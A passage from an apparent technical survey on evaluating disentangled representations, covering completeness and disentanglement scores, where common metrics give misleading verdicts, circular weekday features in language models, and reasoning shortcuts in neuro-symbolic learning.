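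The completeness score cannot distinguish a code that needs several variables to represent a concept from one that stores the concept redundantly. When Carbonneau and colleagues encoded four angles as sines and cosines, random forest probes gave the code a completeness of 0.7, the same as for their code that stored each concept twice.

### Concepts with many values or several parts

A concept can also have more values than one variable can take. QLAE, Hsu and colleagues' model, restricts each variable to ten values, and it learned concepts with up to 40 values by using several variables for each. Two such variables can work like the tens and units of a number, which gives 100 combinations. If all 40 values are equally common, one variable can hold at most log 10 / log 40, or 62 per cent, of the information about the concept. The units variable would be hard to interpret by itself, since a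 3 could mean 3, 13, 23 or 33.

A concept with four values can be easier to use when it is encoded in two variables rather than one. Ridgeway and Mozer compare a code that puts the four values in a row on one variable with codes that spread them over two. If the values are four shapes placed at 0, 1, 2 and 3, no single threshold separates the shape at 1 from the rest, because it has neighbours on both sides. If the shapes are at the corners of a square, one straight line can separate any of them from the others. The two-variable code is therefore less compact but more explicit for a linear probe. Ridgeway and Mozer add that a Gaussian classifier, which models each value as a cloud of points, could easily decode the values from either code.

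Other concepts combine several simpler ones. Carbonneau and colleagues give the example of the light source in a picture, which has a position, direction, colour, shape, size and intensity. A speaker's voice includes pitch and speech rate, which are fairly easy to measure, and many other attributes that even speech experts cannot list. They conclude that completeness is worth measuring only if one can identify atomic concepts, those with a single dimension, and that this is often difficult or impossible outside the laboratory.

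Completeness therefore depends on how finely someone divides the concepts. InfoGAN scored well on the teapot's red, green and blue, which Eastwood and Williams listed separately. If they had kept the same model and images but listed colour as one concept, and a probe had relied equally on three variables to predict it, the completeness for colour would have been 1 − log₁₀ 3 = 0.52.

### Language model features with more than one dimension

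Researchers who study language models have often assumed that each concept lies along a single line in a model's activations. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for exceptions. To distinguish a two-dimensional concept from two one-dimensional concepts that happen to be found together, they called a feature reducible if some rotation and shift separates it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active at the same time. Latitude and longitude could be an example of independent parts, and dog breeds of parts that are never active together. A feature that can't be separated in this way is irreducible.

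To find candidates, they grouped sparse autoencoder features that point in similar directions and examined the activations that each group reconstructs. In GPT-2, they found three circles, one each for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, all arranged in order. Mistral 7B, a larger model, had circles for days and months. The GPT-2 groups for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a combined measure of irreducibility.

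When the days of the week lie on a circle, no single axis is a satisfactory variable for the concept. If Monday is at angle 0, Tuesday and Sunday both have a cosine of 0.62, so the cosine axis can't distinguish them. Any other pair of perpendicular axes would also describe the circle equally well, so "the cosine of the weekday" isn't a natural concept. But the circle as a whole is convenient for arithmetic, because adding two days is a rotation by two sevenths of a turn, whichever day we start from.

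Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by asking questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months, while Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The researchers then replaced the starting day's position on the circle with another day's, and set everything else at that point in the model to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the entire layer did. When they tried positions inside and outside the circle in Mistral 7B, the results suggested that the model uses the angle to identify the day. Phrases such as "very early on Monday" also had positions nearer to Sunday, as one would expect if the circle represents continuous time.

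This is good evidence that the plane of the circle is enough to determine the answer. It doesn't rule out other copies of the weekday elsewhere in the activations, since the experiment averaged those away by design. GPT-2 also has a circle but got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right, so having a circle doesn't mean a model can do the arithmetic. Engels and colleagues found few interpretable features of this kind and don't know why. There may not be many, or their method may miss those with more than two dimensions. Still, they question whether individual sparse autoencoder features are the right units for understanding what a model computes, since a sparse autoencoder tends to divide a circle among many features.

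### Redundancy, and why some researchers rank compactness last

Ridgeway and Mozer accept that compactness (completeness) makes a representation easier to interpret. They leave it out of their definition of disentanglement because of the case of angles, and because requiring the smallest possible code leaves few acceptable solutions, so training may get stuck before it finds one. For example, with five concepts and ten variables, there are 30,240 ways to give each concept one variable and leave five unused, but 5,103,000 ways to use all ten variables so that each represents one concept and no concept is missing. The larger set is plausibly easier to reach, but Ridgeway and Mozer offer no experiment that tests this.

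Redundant variables can also correct errors. If three variables each give the right colour for 90 per cent of images and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right for 97 per cent. This isn't always a reason to keep all three, because the network could often compute the vote and store the result in one variable. Redundancy is more useful when the errors arise in the variables themselves, as they do when a VAE draws their values at random.

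Hsu and colleagues rank modularity (disentanglement) first in importance, explicitness second and compactness "a distant third". They point out that perfect modularity and perfect compactness are incompatible if there are more active variables than concepts. With seven active variables and five concepts, for example, modularity requires each variable to carry information about exactly one concept, so at least one concept must have more than one variable. They think modularity should take priority in that case.

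Their own results include such a trade-off. On Shapes3D, QLAE was slightly less compact than the β-TCVAE but much more modular (0.95 against 0.61). A typical QLAE variable is much easier to name, although a concept may need more than one. This supports putting modularity first when the two conflict. It gives weaker support for disregarding compactness, because a model with spare variables could also switch them off.

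### Completeness for groups of variables

One way to handle the hard cases is to keep the one-to-one mapping but pair each concept with a group of variables. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018) does this by replacing the list of concepts with transformations, such as moving or rotating an object, and requiring each independent set of transformations to affect only its own part of the representation. That part can have one dimension or several, depending on the structure of the transformations. *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* (2022) restates the definition and stresses that it assumes no particular number of dimensions or choice of axes. A cosine and sine together would be an acceptable representation of rotation, and so would any rotated version of the pair. Mahon and colleagues observe, however, that such definitions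 allow several variables per concept in theory, while the accompanying examples and claimed benefits concern single variables.

Dang-Nhu (2021), in *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations*, turned the idea into a score. We first scale the importance matrix so that all its entries add up to 1, and treat them as joint probabilities. We then add together the entries that belong to the same group of variables and the same group of concepts. Completeness for the groups is

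C_group = 1 − H_U(variable group | concept group),

where H_U is the remaining uncertainty about the variable group once we know the concept group, measured with logarithms to base U, the number of variable groups. Disentanglement for groups swaps the two roles.

For example, suppose v1 and v2 each have half of the importance for azimuth, v3 has all of the importance for colour, and v4 is unused. The ordinary completeness for azimuth is 0.5. If the groups are {v1, v2} and {v3, v4}, azimuth lies entirely in the first group, so its group completeness is 1. If v1 and v3 had shared azimuth instead, its ordinary completeness would still be 0.5, but its group completeness would be 0. The group score therefore falls only when a concept is split between groups.

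Dang-Nhu applied the score to models that describe a picture of several objects with slots, each of which is a group of variables meant for one object. The object-level score asks whether each object has its own slot. The property-level score ignores which slot is involved and asks whether a property such as colour always has the same variable within a slot. Dang-Nhu proved that the two limit the ordinary score from below:

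C ≥ C_object + C_property − 1.

If both are perfect, ordinary completeness is perfect too. When every variable and every concept is its own group, the group score equals the ordinary score.

On Multi-dSprites, a dataset of pictures with several flat shapes, the model GENESIS had an object-level completeness of 0.91 and a property-level completeness of 0.60. One version of the model MONet scored 0.75 and 0.74. A single overall score would have hidden that GENESIS was better at keeping objects in separate slots, while this version of MONet was better at keeping each property in one variable. By the inequality, GENESIS's ordinary completeness is at least 0.51.

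On CLEVR6, which has more realistic three-dimensional scenes, GENESIS's object-level completeness fell to 0.52. Dang-Nhu considers about 50 per cent decent because the logarithm lowers the score quickly, and says that an object shared equally by two of six slots would score 57 per cent. The formula gives 61 per cent for six slots and 57 per cent for five. Either way, 0.52 means that a typical object effectively occupies more than two slots.

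The object-level score also revealed a problem that was not visible in the pictures. When Dang-Nhu removed the part of GENESIS's training that encourages disentanglement, the model's object-level completeness on Multi-dSprites dropped from 0.91 to 0.65, but a standard measure of how well it divides the image into objects rose from 0.85 to 0.96. A model can therefore draw the boundaries between objects more accurately while mixing up information about them in its slots.

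### What groups cannot fix

The groups in Dang-Nhu's score are the model's slots, which are fixed in advance. An ordinary code has no slots, and ten variables can be divided into groups in 115,975 ways. Someone who chooses the groups after seeing the importance matrix can make almost any model look good. For example, a single group of all ten variables would contain every concept completely. A high group score is informative only if the groups are small and were chosen for an independent reason, such as the model's design or a known dependence between the concepts.

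Bouchacourt and colleagues show that even well-chosen groups of variables fail for some concepts. Their example is an equilateral triangle, which looks the same after a rotation of 120°. If we alter one corner very slightly, the images before and after the rotation are almost identical. A group of variables that represents the rotation must still give them clearly different values, so the encoder cannot be continuous. The paper proves that for a large family of transformations, including rotations and shifts, no continuous encoder can confine a transformation's effect to its own group of variables for all images.

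The teapot avoids this problem when it turns because its handle and spout make it look different at every angle, but a dataset with many shapes does not avoid it. Bouchacourt and colleagues trained VAEs on rotated handwritten digits. With only the digit 4, one variable came close to controlling rotation, but with all ten digits, the effect of rotation spread over many dimensions. They also trained a network on 2,000 simple shapes, with two variables reserved for rotation. It failed on many of the shapes, replacing the input with a different, stereotypical shape. The theorem rules out only perfect separation, and they accept that their experiments cannot exclude better results from a larger model with more training. One could also object that a perfectly symmetrical triangle has no unique orientation for a model to represent.

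An alternative to giving each concept its own variable is to give each transformation its own operation on the whole code. Applying the operation for "rotate by 90°" to an image's code must give the same result as rotating the image and then encoding it. As with a separate variable, an engineer can rotate the object without changing anything else, but no one can identify which variables contain the angle.

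When two variables together represent an object's azimuth, a reader who knows which two they are can calculate the angle from them or replace both at once. If the group is complete, the reader can also delete both and be sure that no other variable still gives the direction. However, the reader cannot name the two variables separately, and a latent traversal of either one alone changes the picture in a way that doesn't correspond to a simple turn of the object. A test that accepts groups can also miss unnecessary variables, because five variables for azimuth pass it as easily as two.

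One remedy for the last problem is to compare the effective number of variables with the smallest number needed to represent the concept. Azimuth needs two, so InfoGAN's 2.6 variables are 1.3 times that minimum and the β-VAE's 5.2 are 2.6 times that minimum. We can work out the minimum for angles and weekdays from their geometry, but nobody knows the minimum for a speaker's voice.

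## Where the scores give the wrong verdict

A score is easiest to check on a representation whose faults we already know. Several researchers have built representations by formula instead of training them, so they know in advance which are one-to-one. Every common score gets some of these cases wrong, whether because of the score's own formula, the probe, or too little data.

### Two concepts assigned to one variable

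Mahon and colleagues start from the variable, here v1, that is partly about colour and partly about shape:

| | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 0 | 0 or 1 at random |
| Circle | 0 or 1 at random | 1 |

As explained earlier, it is right about each concept for 75 per cent of images. They then compare two codes that both contain v1. In code A, the only other variable, v2, is noise. In code B, v2 gives the right shape for 70 per cent of images. They regard B as closer to the ideal, because an engineer would only have to remove shape from v1, whereas A also needs a variable for shape. Most of the scores rank the codes the other way round:

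| Score | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| MIG | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| SAP | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Completeness (C) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Disentanglement (D) | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Single-neuron score | 0.25 | 0.45 |

For C and D, the table uses each variable's accuracy, adjusted for chance, as its importance. MIG, SAP and C fall because the best variable is chosen separately for each concept. That variable is v1 for both colour and shape, so the extra information about shape in v2 counts as splitting. D rises because v2 is only about shape. C and D are therefore less misleading as a pair than as an average. The average falls from 0.50 to 0.40, and Mahon and colleagues use it as their evidence against the two scores.

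Their remedy is to give each concept a different variable, choosing the pairs that have the most mutual information in total. They describe this as missing from all existing metrics, but the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) already does it. Their single-neuron score then measures how well each concept's own variable predicts it. They sort the variable's values into as many bins as the concept has values, match bins to values, and calculate

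max(0, (a − r) / (1 − r)),

where a is the share of images in the right bin and r is the share expected by chance. In code B, colour scores 0.5 and shape 0.4, which gives the average of 0.45.

The problem also occurs in trained models. In a β-TCVAE trained on Shapes3D, the same variable had the most mutual information with both size and colour. Mahon and colleagues found similar cases in several other models.

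### Information hidden in a combination of variables

Suppose v1 gives an object's colour directly and v4 gives its shape. The other two variables, v2 and v3, are each 0 or 1, and they match for blue objects and differ for yellow ones (an exclusive-or relationship). Neither v2 nor v3 alone contains any information about colour, but together they determine it.

MIG, SAP and InfoC are all 1 for colour, because they measure each variable separately. C is also 1 with a linear probe, which needs only v1. Yet deleting v1 would remove no information about colour from the code.

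With a forest, the result depends on the rule for choosing splits. If each tree always uses the most useful split, it splits on v1 first, after which the other variables add no information about colour, so C is 1. *Understanding Random Forests* derives the importances for trees that split on randomly chosen variables, given unlimited data. By that formula, v1 has two-thirds of the importance for colour, and v2 and v3 have a sixth each, so C is 0.37.

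Mahon and colleagues detect such cases with a knockout score. They train one neural network to predict a concept from all the variables and another to predict it from all except the concept's own variable. The score is the difference between their accuracies. In the example, the score for colour is 0 because v2 and v3 make up for the loss of v1.

Tokui and Sato (2021), in *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition*, reach a similar test from information theory. They divide the whole code's information about a concept into four parts: what only variable i provides, what only the remaining variables provide, what both provide (redundancy), and what emerges only when we combine them (synergy). Researchers disagree about how to define these parts exactly, but under any of the definitions the part unique to variable i is at least

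I(vᵢ; z) − I(all other variables; z).

Their score, UniBound, takes the highest value of this difference for each concept, replaces negative values with 0, divides by the concept's entropy and averages over concepts. For colour in the exclusive-or example, both terms of the difference are 1 bit, so UniBound is 0.

Tokui and Sato also tested copies that were scrambled rather than hidden in an exclusive-or. They took a code with one slightly noisy variable for each of five concepts and added five variables containing a rotated copy of the whole code. As the noise in the copy shrank to zero, MIG fell only from 1.63 to 1.47, while UniBound fell from 1.63 to 0. (Both can exceed 1 here because the concepts are continuous.) Among models trained on dSprites, a set of images of simple shapes, FactorVAE had a higher MIG than the β-VAE but a low UniBound. It had apparently stored the same information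 in several variables.

A neural network given all the variables of a β-VAE trained on Shapes3D predicted the concepts with an average accuracy of 99.8 per cent. In the knockout test, removing the variable paired with a concept lowered accuracy by only 8 percentage points. For another model, PartedVAE, accuracy fell by 60 points, so its paired variables were much harder to replace. Mahon and colleagues point out that the β-VAE's redundancy is also a form of fault tolerance, which engineers may want.

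### Predicting performance on unfamiliar combinations

To find out which scores are useful in practice, Mahon and colleagues checked whether models could handle familiar shapes and sizes in new combinations. They chose one shape and one size, removed every image that had both, and trained the model and a classifier on the rest. They then tested the classifier on identifying the shape and size in the removed images. They repeated this with five to eight combinations per dataset.

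Most models failed on combinations of concepts that had been removed from the training data. On Shapes3D, after adjustment for chance, the β-VAE identified both concepts in 15 per cent of the removed images, compared with almost 100 per cent when the test images were a random sample. The best model reached 30 per cent. On dSprites and MPI3D, no model exceeded 3 per cent. A model trained with full concept labels did no better, scoring 100 per cent on the random sample from Shapes3D and 0 on the new combinations.

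The table gives the correlation between each score and accuracy on the new combinations.

| Score | All three datasets | Shapes3D only |
|---|---|---|
| Single-neuron | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Knockout | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| MIG | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Completeness | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| Disentanglement | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Informativeness | 0.54 | 0.74 |

The single-neuron score comes first in both columns, but its lead over completeness on Shapes3D means very little because that column is based on only six models. With six points, a correlation of 0.85 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 1. The other column has 18 points, but the twelve from dSprites and MPI3D all have close to zero accuracy, so it partly measures which scores are lower on those datasets. I would not choose a score on this evidence alone.

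### A circuit with two degrees of freedom

Joshi and colleagues argue that such failures are predictable because every score relies on assumptions about how the true concepts depend on one another and about the encoder's structure. A score fails when either assumption is wrong.

They illustrate the dependence between concepts with an electrical circuit. Current flows through a resistor, and sensors record its state. There are four concepts: temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V. We can measure all four separately but cannot vary them separately, because two laws connect them:

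R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀)) and V = IR.

R₀ is the resistance at a reference temperature T₀, and α describes the material. The temperature and the current determine the other two concepts, so the four have only two degrees of freedom.

The circuit contains every relationship that Joshi and colleagues consider. Temperature and current are independent if separate sources set them, and correlated if a thermostat links them. Temperature alone determines resistance, while current and resistance together determine voltage. Scores are usually computed as if each concept on the list were free to vary. That holds for independent and correlated concepts, but not for resistance or voltage, because other concepts on the list determine them completely.

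On the encoder's side, a code may have one variable per concept, which is either a scaled copy or a curved function of that concept. A code may also mix concepts, omit some, or have more variables than concepts. Joshi and colleagues added a code of random numbers as a control. They usually used five concepts and 1,000 samples.

The main experiments cover D, MCC and R² (the share of each concept's variance that a probe explains). Completeness was not tested and appears only in an appendix, which gives a formula and a proof about lost concepts, so its behaviour in the other cases has to be worked out from the definition.

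### Correlated concepts

Suppose both variables of a code equal T + I, where T is temperature and I is current, on the same scale. The two concepts can't be recovered separately from this code. Joshi and colleagues show that each variable's correlation with each concept is √((1 + ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the concepts. MCC is therefore 0.71 when temperature and current are independent and 0.97 when ρ is 0.9, although the code separates them no better in the second case. In their experiments, MCC also reached 0.97 for codes that mixed correlated concepts without losing information.

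R² has been recommended for correlated concepts because reversible mixing does not change it, but this also means it cannot detect such mixing. For the code that stores only T + I, R² also rises with the correlation, from 0.50 to 0.95. Testing on data where the two concepts vary independently would expose the problem, if such data exist.

Completeness can also be wrong in the opposite direction, with a low score for an encoder that gives each concept its own variable. Suppose v1 is temperature plus noise and v2 is current plus noise, and the noise variance is a quarter of the concept's variance. If the two concepts are independent, C is 1. If the concepts have a correlation of 0.8, the best linear probe for temperature also uses v2, because current helps to correct the noise in v1. The importance shares of v1 and v2 are then 0.75 and 0.25, and C falls to 0.19 even though the encoder hasn't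 changed.

### Lost concepts

Joshi and colleagues next removed concepts from a code and kept perfect copies of the rest. MCC stayed at 1 even when only one of ten concepts remained, because their version of MCC averages only over the pairs it can form. R² correctly fell to about 0.1.

The paper describes D inconsistently. Its overview reports that D stays perfect when nine of ten concepts are missing, and its appendix proves that D and C both approach 1 as the sample grows. But two plot captions describe D as falling when concepts are missing.

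How the importance matrix is treated could explain the difference. Suppose there are ten concepts and ten variables, where v1 is a copy of colour and the other nine are noise. With unlimited data, a lasso probe gives every variable a weight of zero for the nine lost concepts. If the averages ignore these empty columns, D and C are both 1. A forest's importances usually add up to 1 for each concept, even if the forest has learned nothing. If it spreads them evenly for the lost concepts, D is 0.08 and C is 0.10. The same code can therefore get perfect or very low D and C scores, and only informativeness shows clearly that nine concepts are missing.

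Disentanglement (D) and completeness (C) can also be high when the code contains only a little information about a concept. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* gives an example in which v1 has an importance of 1 for the first concept, while v2 has 0.01 for the first and 0.09 for the second. D and C are both 0.96, although the code contains very little about the second concept.

A code that contains only temperature and current loses nothing about the circuit by omitting voltage, because the other two determine it. When a single concept determined another, D and R² correctly stayed near 1 after the redundant one was dropped. When a concept depended on two others, like voltage, no score showed that the omission was harmless. Completeness (C) also penalises this code because a probe for voltage needs both variables. If the probe uses them equally, C for voltage is 0, the lowest possible score,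 even though neither variable is redundant.

### Extra variables and random codes

Joshi and colleagues argue that a score should not change when a code gains variables but represents the concepts equally well. None of the scores passed this test for every type of code. When the researchers spread each concept over more variables, without mixing concepts, MCC fell from about 0.85 with two variables per concept to 0.65 with ten, while D stayed near 1.

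For codes in which every variable was a mixture of concepts, D rose from 0.42 with 1.5 variables per concept to 0.80 with ten, even though the variables in the larger codes were just as mixed. A larger code probably makes it easier for the probe to use different variables for different concepts, as with the raw pixels earlier.

Random codes should score 0, but with small samples some variable will match each concept by luck. Joshi and colleagues estimate that MCC for a random code is at least about

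√(2 ln L / n),

where L is the number of variables and n the number of samples. In their experiments, a random code with half as many variables as samples scored 0.83. They advise against trusting MCC when L/n is above 0.1.

That rule doesn't follow from their formula, which depends far more on n than on L. The formula gives 0.48 for 10 variables (L) and 20 samples (n). It gives only 0.18 for a language model layer with 4,096 variables and 500 samples, although the L/n ratio is 16 times as high. Calculating the score for a random code with the same L and n is safer than relying on the ratio.

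Completeness has a chance level too. A lasso probe never needs more non-zero weights than it has training samples, so a concept's effective number of variables is at most n. If the probe uses any variables at all, then

C ≥ 1 − log n / log L.

With 16,384 variables and 500 samples, C is at least 0.36 even if the code is pure noise.

### How completeness depends on the size of the code

As shown earlier, when m variables share a concept equally,

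C = 1 − log m / log L.

The second term shrinks as L grows, so the same splitting looks less serious in a larger code:

| Variables sharing the concept | L = 4 | L = 16 | L = 512 | L = 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 10 | – | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 100 | – | – | 0.26 | 0.53 |

Adding variables that are always 0 raises a model's completeness. For example, 16,380 of them raise the completeness of a four-variable code from 0.50 to 0.93, but a reader still has to find the same two variables. Disentanglement does not change, because its logarithm depends on the number of concepts, not the number of variables.

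The completeness score C can even rise as a concept is split across more variables. Suppose one variable has 80 per cent of a concept's importance and the others share the rest equally. With 4 variables, C is 0.48 and the effective number of variables is 2.1. With 16,384, C is 0.75 and the effective number is 11.5. As the number of variables L increases, C approaches 0.8, the main variable's share, while the effective number grows without limit.

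Completeness scores from codes of different sizes are not comparable, because adding unused variables can change the score. Unused variables don't affect the effective number of variables, L^(1−C), so it can be compared across sizes. A score C from a code of size L can also be converted to another size L′ with the formula 1 − (1 − C) log L / log L′.

### Exact duplicates

If v1 and v2 are identical copies of colour, a linear probe's prediction depends only on the sum of their weights. Weights of 1 and 0 therefore predict exactly as well as weights of 0.5 and 0.5, and the probe's penalty determines which weights it learns.

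The lasso's penalty is the same in both cases, as in the earlier experiment with copied concepts, so the result depends on details of the software, such as which variable it adjusts first. Ridge regression, another linear method, penalises a² + b², which is 1 for the uneven weights and 0.5 for the even ones, so it always shares the weight equally. In a code with four variables, C for colour is then 0.5, while the lasso can give anything from 0.5 to 1.

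Near-copies of a variable cause a similar problem. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (2013) describes earlier work showing that the lasso tends to keep only one of a set of correlated variables, chosen more or less at random. It could therefore keep a different variable on a new sample of images, with C close to 1 both times. A researcher who looked only at the score would not notice that the "colour variable" had changed.

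Random forests tend to share importance among copies of a variable. According to *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021), adding an exact copy of a variable lowers its importance but leaves the total over all variables the same, so unrelated variables may gain. Suppose that colour depends on whether v1 and v2 differ. In the idealised forest with random splits, v1 and v2 each have half the importance. If we add a copy of v1, then v1 and its copy have a sixth each, and v2's share rises to two-thirds even though v2 itself has not changed.

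The knockout score does not depend on how a probe divides importance among copies. If colour has two copies, the score is 0, because the probe can still recover colour from one copy when the other is removed.

### What a careful report includes

Researchers rarely publish enough to rule these problems out. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 on causal representation learning and nonlinear independent component analysis, and observed that papers routinely rely on a single score. MCC was the most common, in 25 papers, followed by R² in nine and the Eastwood and Williams scores in two.

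A report that gives D and C should also give informativeness, measured on images that the probe has not seen. It should list C and informativeness for each concept, and either D for each variable or the importance matrix itself. If the probe cannot predict a concept, it is better to leave that concept's completeness blank than to average it with the others. The report should also state how it treats empty columns, since that choice alone changed D from 1 to 0.08 in the example with nine lost concepts.

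A reader also needs the type of probe, its settings, the sample size, and the number of variables, L. With L, the reader can convert completeness into an effective number. Joshi and colleagues found that D needs about 500 samples to stabilize, even with five concepts, and more when the code is large.

They also recommend calculating every score for a random code with the same numbers of variables, samples and concepts. A convenient way to make one is to shuffle the real codes among the images, which keeps the relationships between variables and removes only their connection to the concepts. For example, a completeness of 0.45 for colour might look like moderate success in a code with 16,384 variables. If the shuffled code scores 0.40, most of that success comes from the probe and the size of the code. The effective number is about 208 variables, far too many to read as a single concept.

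## Getting a model to learn a one-to-one mapping

A careful report can show that a model has mixed or split its concepts, but getting a one-to-one mapping requires influencing what the model learns. Unlabelled data alone isn't enough. Labels, related pairs of images and restrictions on the network's design all help, though a model can still learn the wrong concepts without losing accuracy on its task.

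### Why unlabelled data are not enough

Suppose that the size and brightness of an object, z₁ and z₂, are independent, and that each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives

u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

As noted earlier, a rotation doesn't change the joint distribution of two such factors. For any decoder that generates images from z₁ and z₂, there is another that takes u₁ and u₂, undoes the rotation and generates the same images. The two models give every image the same probability, so we can't tell them apart using unlabelled data, however much we have. But only the first model has a separate variable for each concept, since each variable in the second mixes size and brightness equally.

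The problem is not peculiar to normal distributions. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that for any two or more independent factors with a probability density, there are infinitely many reversible functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z and

∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for all i and j.

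In other words, every new variable depends on every factor, but the data look the same.

One way to construct such a function is to convert each factor to a normal variable, rotate, and convert back. If size and brightness are uniform between 0 and 1, an object with size 0.9 and brightness 0.5 has normal values of 1.28 and 0. Rotation turns both values into 0.91, which converts back to 0.82. If the brightness rises to 0.9 while the size stays the same, both new variables change, to 0.50 and 0.97.

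Under the theorem, a method can still succeed on a particular dataset, but only if its inductive biases, or built-in assumptions, happen to suit the way the data arose. Locatello and colleagues tested the inductive biases of the methods current in 2018. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six variants of the variational autoencoder on seven datasets of simple images, with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds for each variant. On average, the choice of variant explained 37 per cent of the variance in the disentanglement scores. Variant and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent. The rest came from the random seed, which often made a model with poor settings score higher than one with good settings.

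A user without labels also could not recognise the lucky runs, because reconstruction error and other quantities that need no labels had no consistent relationship with the scores. Settings that scored best on one labelled dataset did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 81 per cent of trials on the same dataset with a new seed, but in only 59 per cent of trials on a randomly chosen dataset.

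In the example with two normal factors, labels giving the true size and brightness of two suitable images are enough to work out the rotation. Curved mixtures need more labels. *GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022) cites later work by Locatello's group in which labels for a small percentage of the images were sufficient.

Pairs of related images can replace labels. If two images differ only in brightness, one variable changes in the original code but both change in the rotated code, so a method that minimizes the number of changes will avoid the rotated code. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* used pairs in which some factors stay the same. Under its assumptions, training requires only the number of factors that differ between the two images, not which ones.

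### Counting the possible mappings

Labels for a task are often much easier to get than labels for concepts. Suppose a model looks at images of two handwritten digits, predicts which digits they are, and applies the rule of addition. Its training data give the sum for each pair of images but not the digits themselves. We can count the ways in which such a model might assign learned digits to true ones:

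| Restriction on the model | Possible maps from true to learned digit pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 100¹⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ |
| Each learned digit depends only on its own image | 10¹⁰ × 10¹⁰ = 10²⁰ |
| The same network also reads both images | 10¹⁰ |

With no restriction, each of the 100 true pairs can map to any of 100 learned pairs. If the model processes the images separately, each of the ten digits can map to any of ten values, which gives 10¹⁰ possible maps for each image. A shared network uses the same map for both images.

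These counts include maps that don't fit the labels. How many maps the labels rule out depends on the restriction. An unrestricted model can replace any pair with another that has the same sum, such as 2 and 6 with 3 and 5. If the training data include every pair, about 5 × 10⁷⁸ of the 10²⁰⁰ maps predict every sum correctly. With a shared network, only the correct map does. When both images show the digit a, the two learned digits are equal and must add up to 2a, so each must be a.

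In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) use the term "disentanglement" for restricting each learned concept to one true concept. This is weaker than a full one-to-one mapping, because several digits may still go to the same value. To test the restriction, they trained three kinds of system on addition until they had 30 nearly perfect models of each kind. None of the models trained with the restriction had learned the wrong digits, but between 83 and 100 per cent of those trained without it had, even though the training data covered every combination.

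### Reasoning shortcuts

A neuro-symbolic predictor uses a neural network to extract concepts and a logical rule to compute the answer from them. A reasoning shortcut is a solution in which the predictor fits the training labels as well as any model can, but its learned concepts don't match the true ones.

The shortcuts return if the addition task is changed so that the model has to predict only whether the sum of the two digits is even or odd. The model can replace every even digit with 0 and every odd digit with 1 and still be right every time. Even with a shared network, 2 × 5¹⁰, or about 19.5 million, maps fit all the labels. Half of them send each digit to any of the five digits with the same parity, and the other half send each digit to any of the five with the opposite parity, which still fits the labels because the two errors cancel.

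The confusion of pedestrians with red lights has the same cause. If the car must stop for either and may go otherwise, a model can mistake any of the three situations that require a stop for another and still choose the correct action. Of the 4⁴ = 256 maps between the four combinations of the two concepts, 3³ = 27 give the correct action every time. If each learned concept could depend only on its own true concept, only the correct map would remain. But both concepts come from the same photograph, so an engineer can't enforce this by processing two images separately. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, emphasise that such shortcuts persist even when the rule is correct and the data are complete and noise-free.

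It is hard to check in advance whether a task allows shortcuts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rule, such as those of arithmetic with remainders, and proves that deciding whether a task has no shortcuts is coNP-complete. This means no known algorithm can do it efficiently for every task, though small tasks like these are still easy to work out by hand.

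Gaps in the training data create further shortcuts. If 4 and 8 appeared only with each other, a network could read 4 as 5 and 8 as 7 and still get the sum right. In one experiment, Marconato and colleagues trained three systems that processed each digit separately, using 16 of the 100 possible pairs, each with two even or two odd digits. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of a model's detections that are right with the share of actual cases it finds, and is 1 for a perfect model. The systems scored from 0.85 to 0.99 on the sums but at most 0.003 on the digits.

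Training the model to reconstruct the images didn't help on this task. Adding labels for some of the digits, together with a penalty that pushes the model to use all ten values, raised the digit scores of two systems to 0.88 and 0.99, but the third reached only 0.42. In a different experiment with very few digit pairs, training on both the sum and the product instead of the sum alone raised the digit scores from 0 to at least 0.98 in all three systems. This worked because few wrong digits have both the right sum and the right product.

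*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) combines separate maps with labelled examples in another way, by comparing each input with a learned centre, or prototype, for each value of a concept. If different digits must keep different values, a shared network has 10! = 3,628,800 possible maps. Labels for seven of the ten digits reduce this to 3! = 6, but the paper's count assumes that a labelled value has its label in every example where it occurs.

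Marconato and colleagues ran a harder test on photographs of driving scenes, with 21 yes-or-no concepts and a rule that linked them to the car's permitted actions. Trained on the actions alone, their system scored 0.71 on the actions and 0.39 on the concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 0.61 but lowered the action score to 0.68. Part of the remaining error came from the labels, because the annotators had marked the concepts needed for a left turn as absent in many images.

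### When the model also learns the rule

The systems above have a fixed rule, but a concept bottleneck model usually learns its rule, the final layer, along with its concepts. The concepts and the rule can then both be wrong in ways that cancel out, which Bortolotti and colleagues (2025) call a joint reasoning shortcut.

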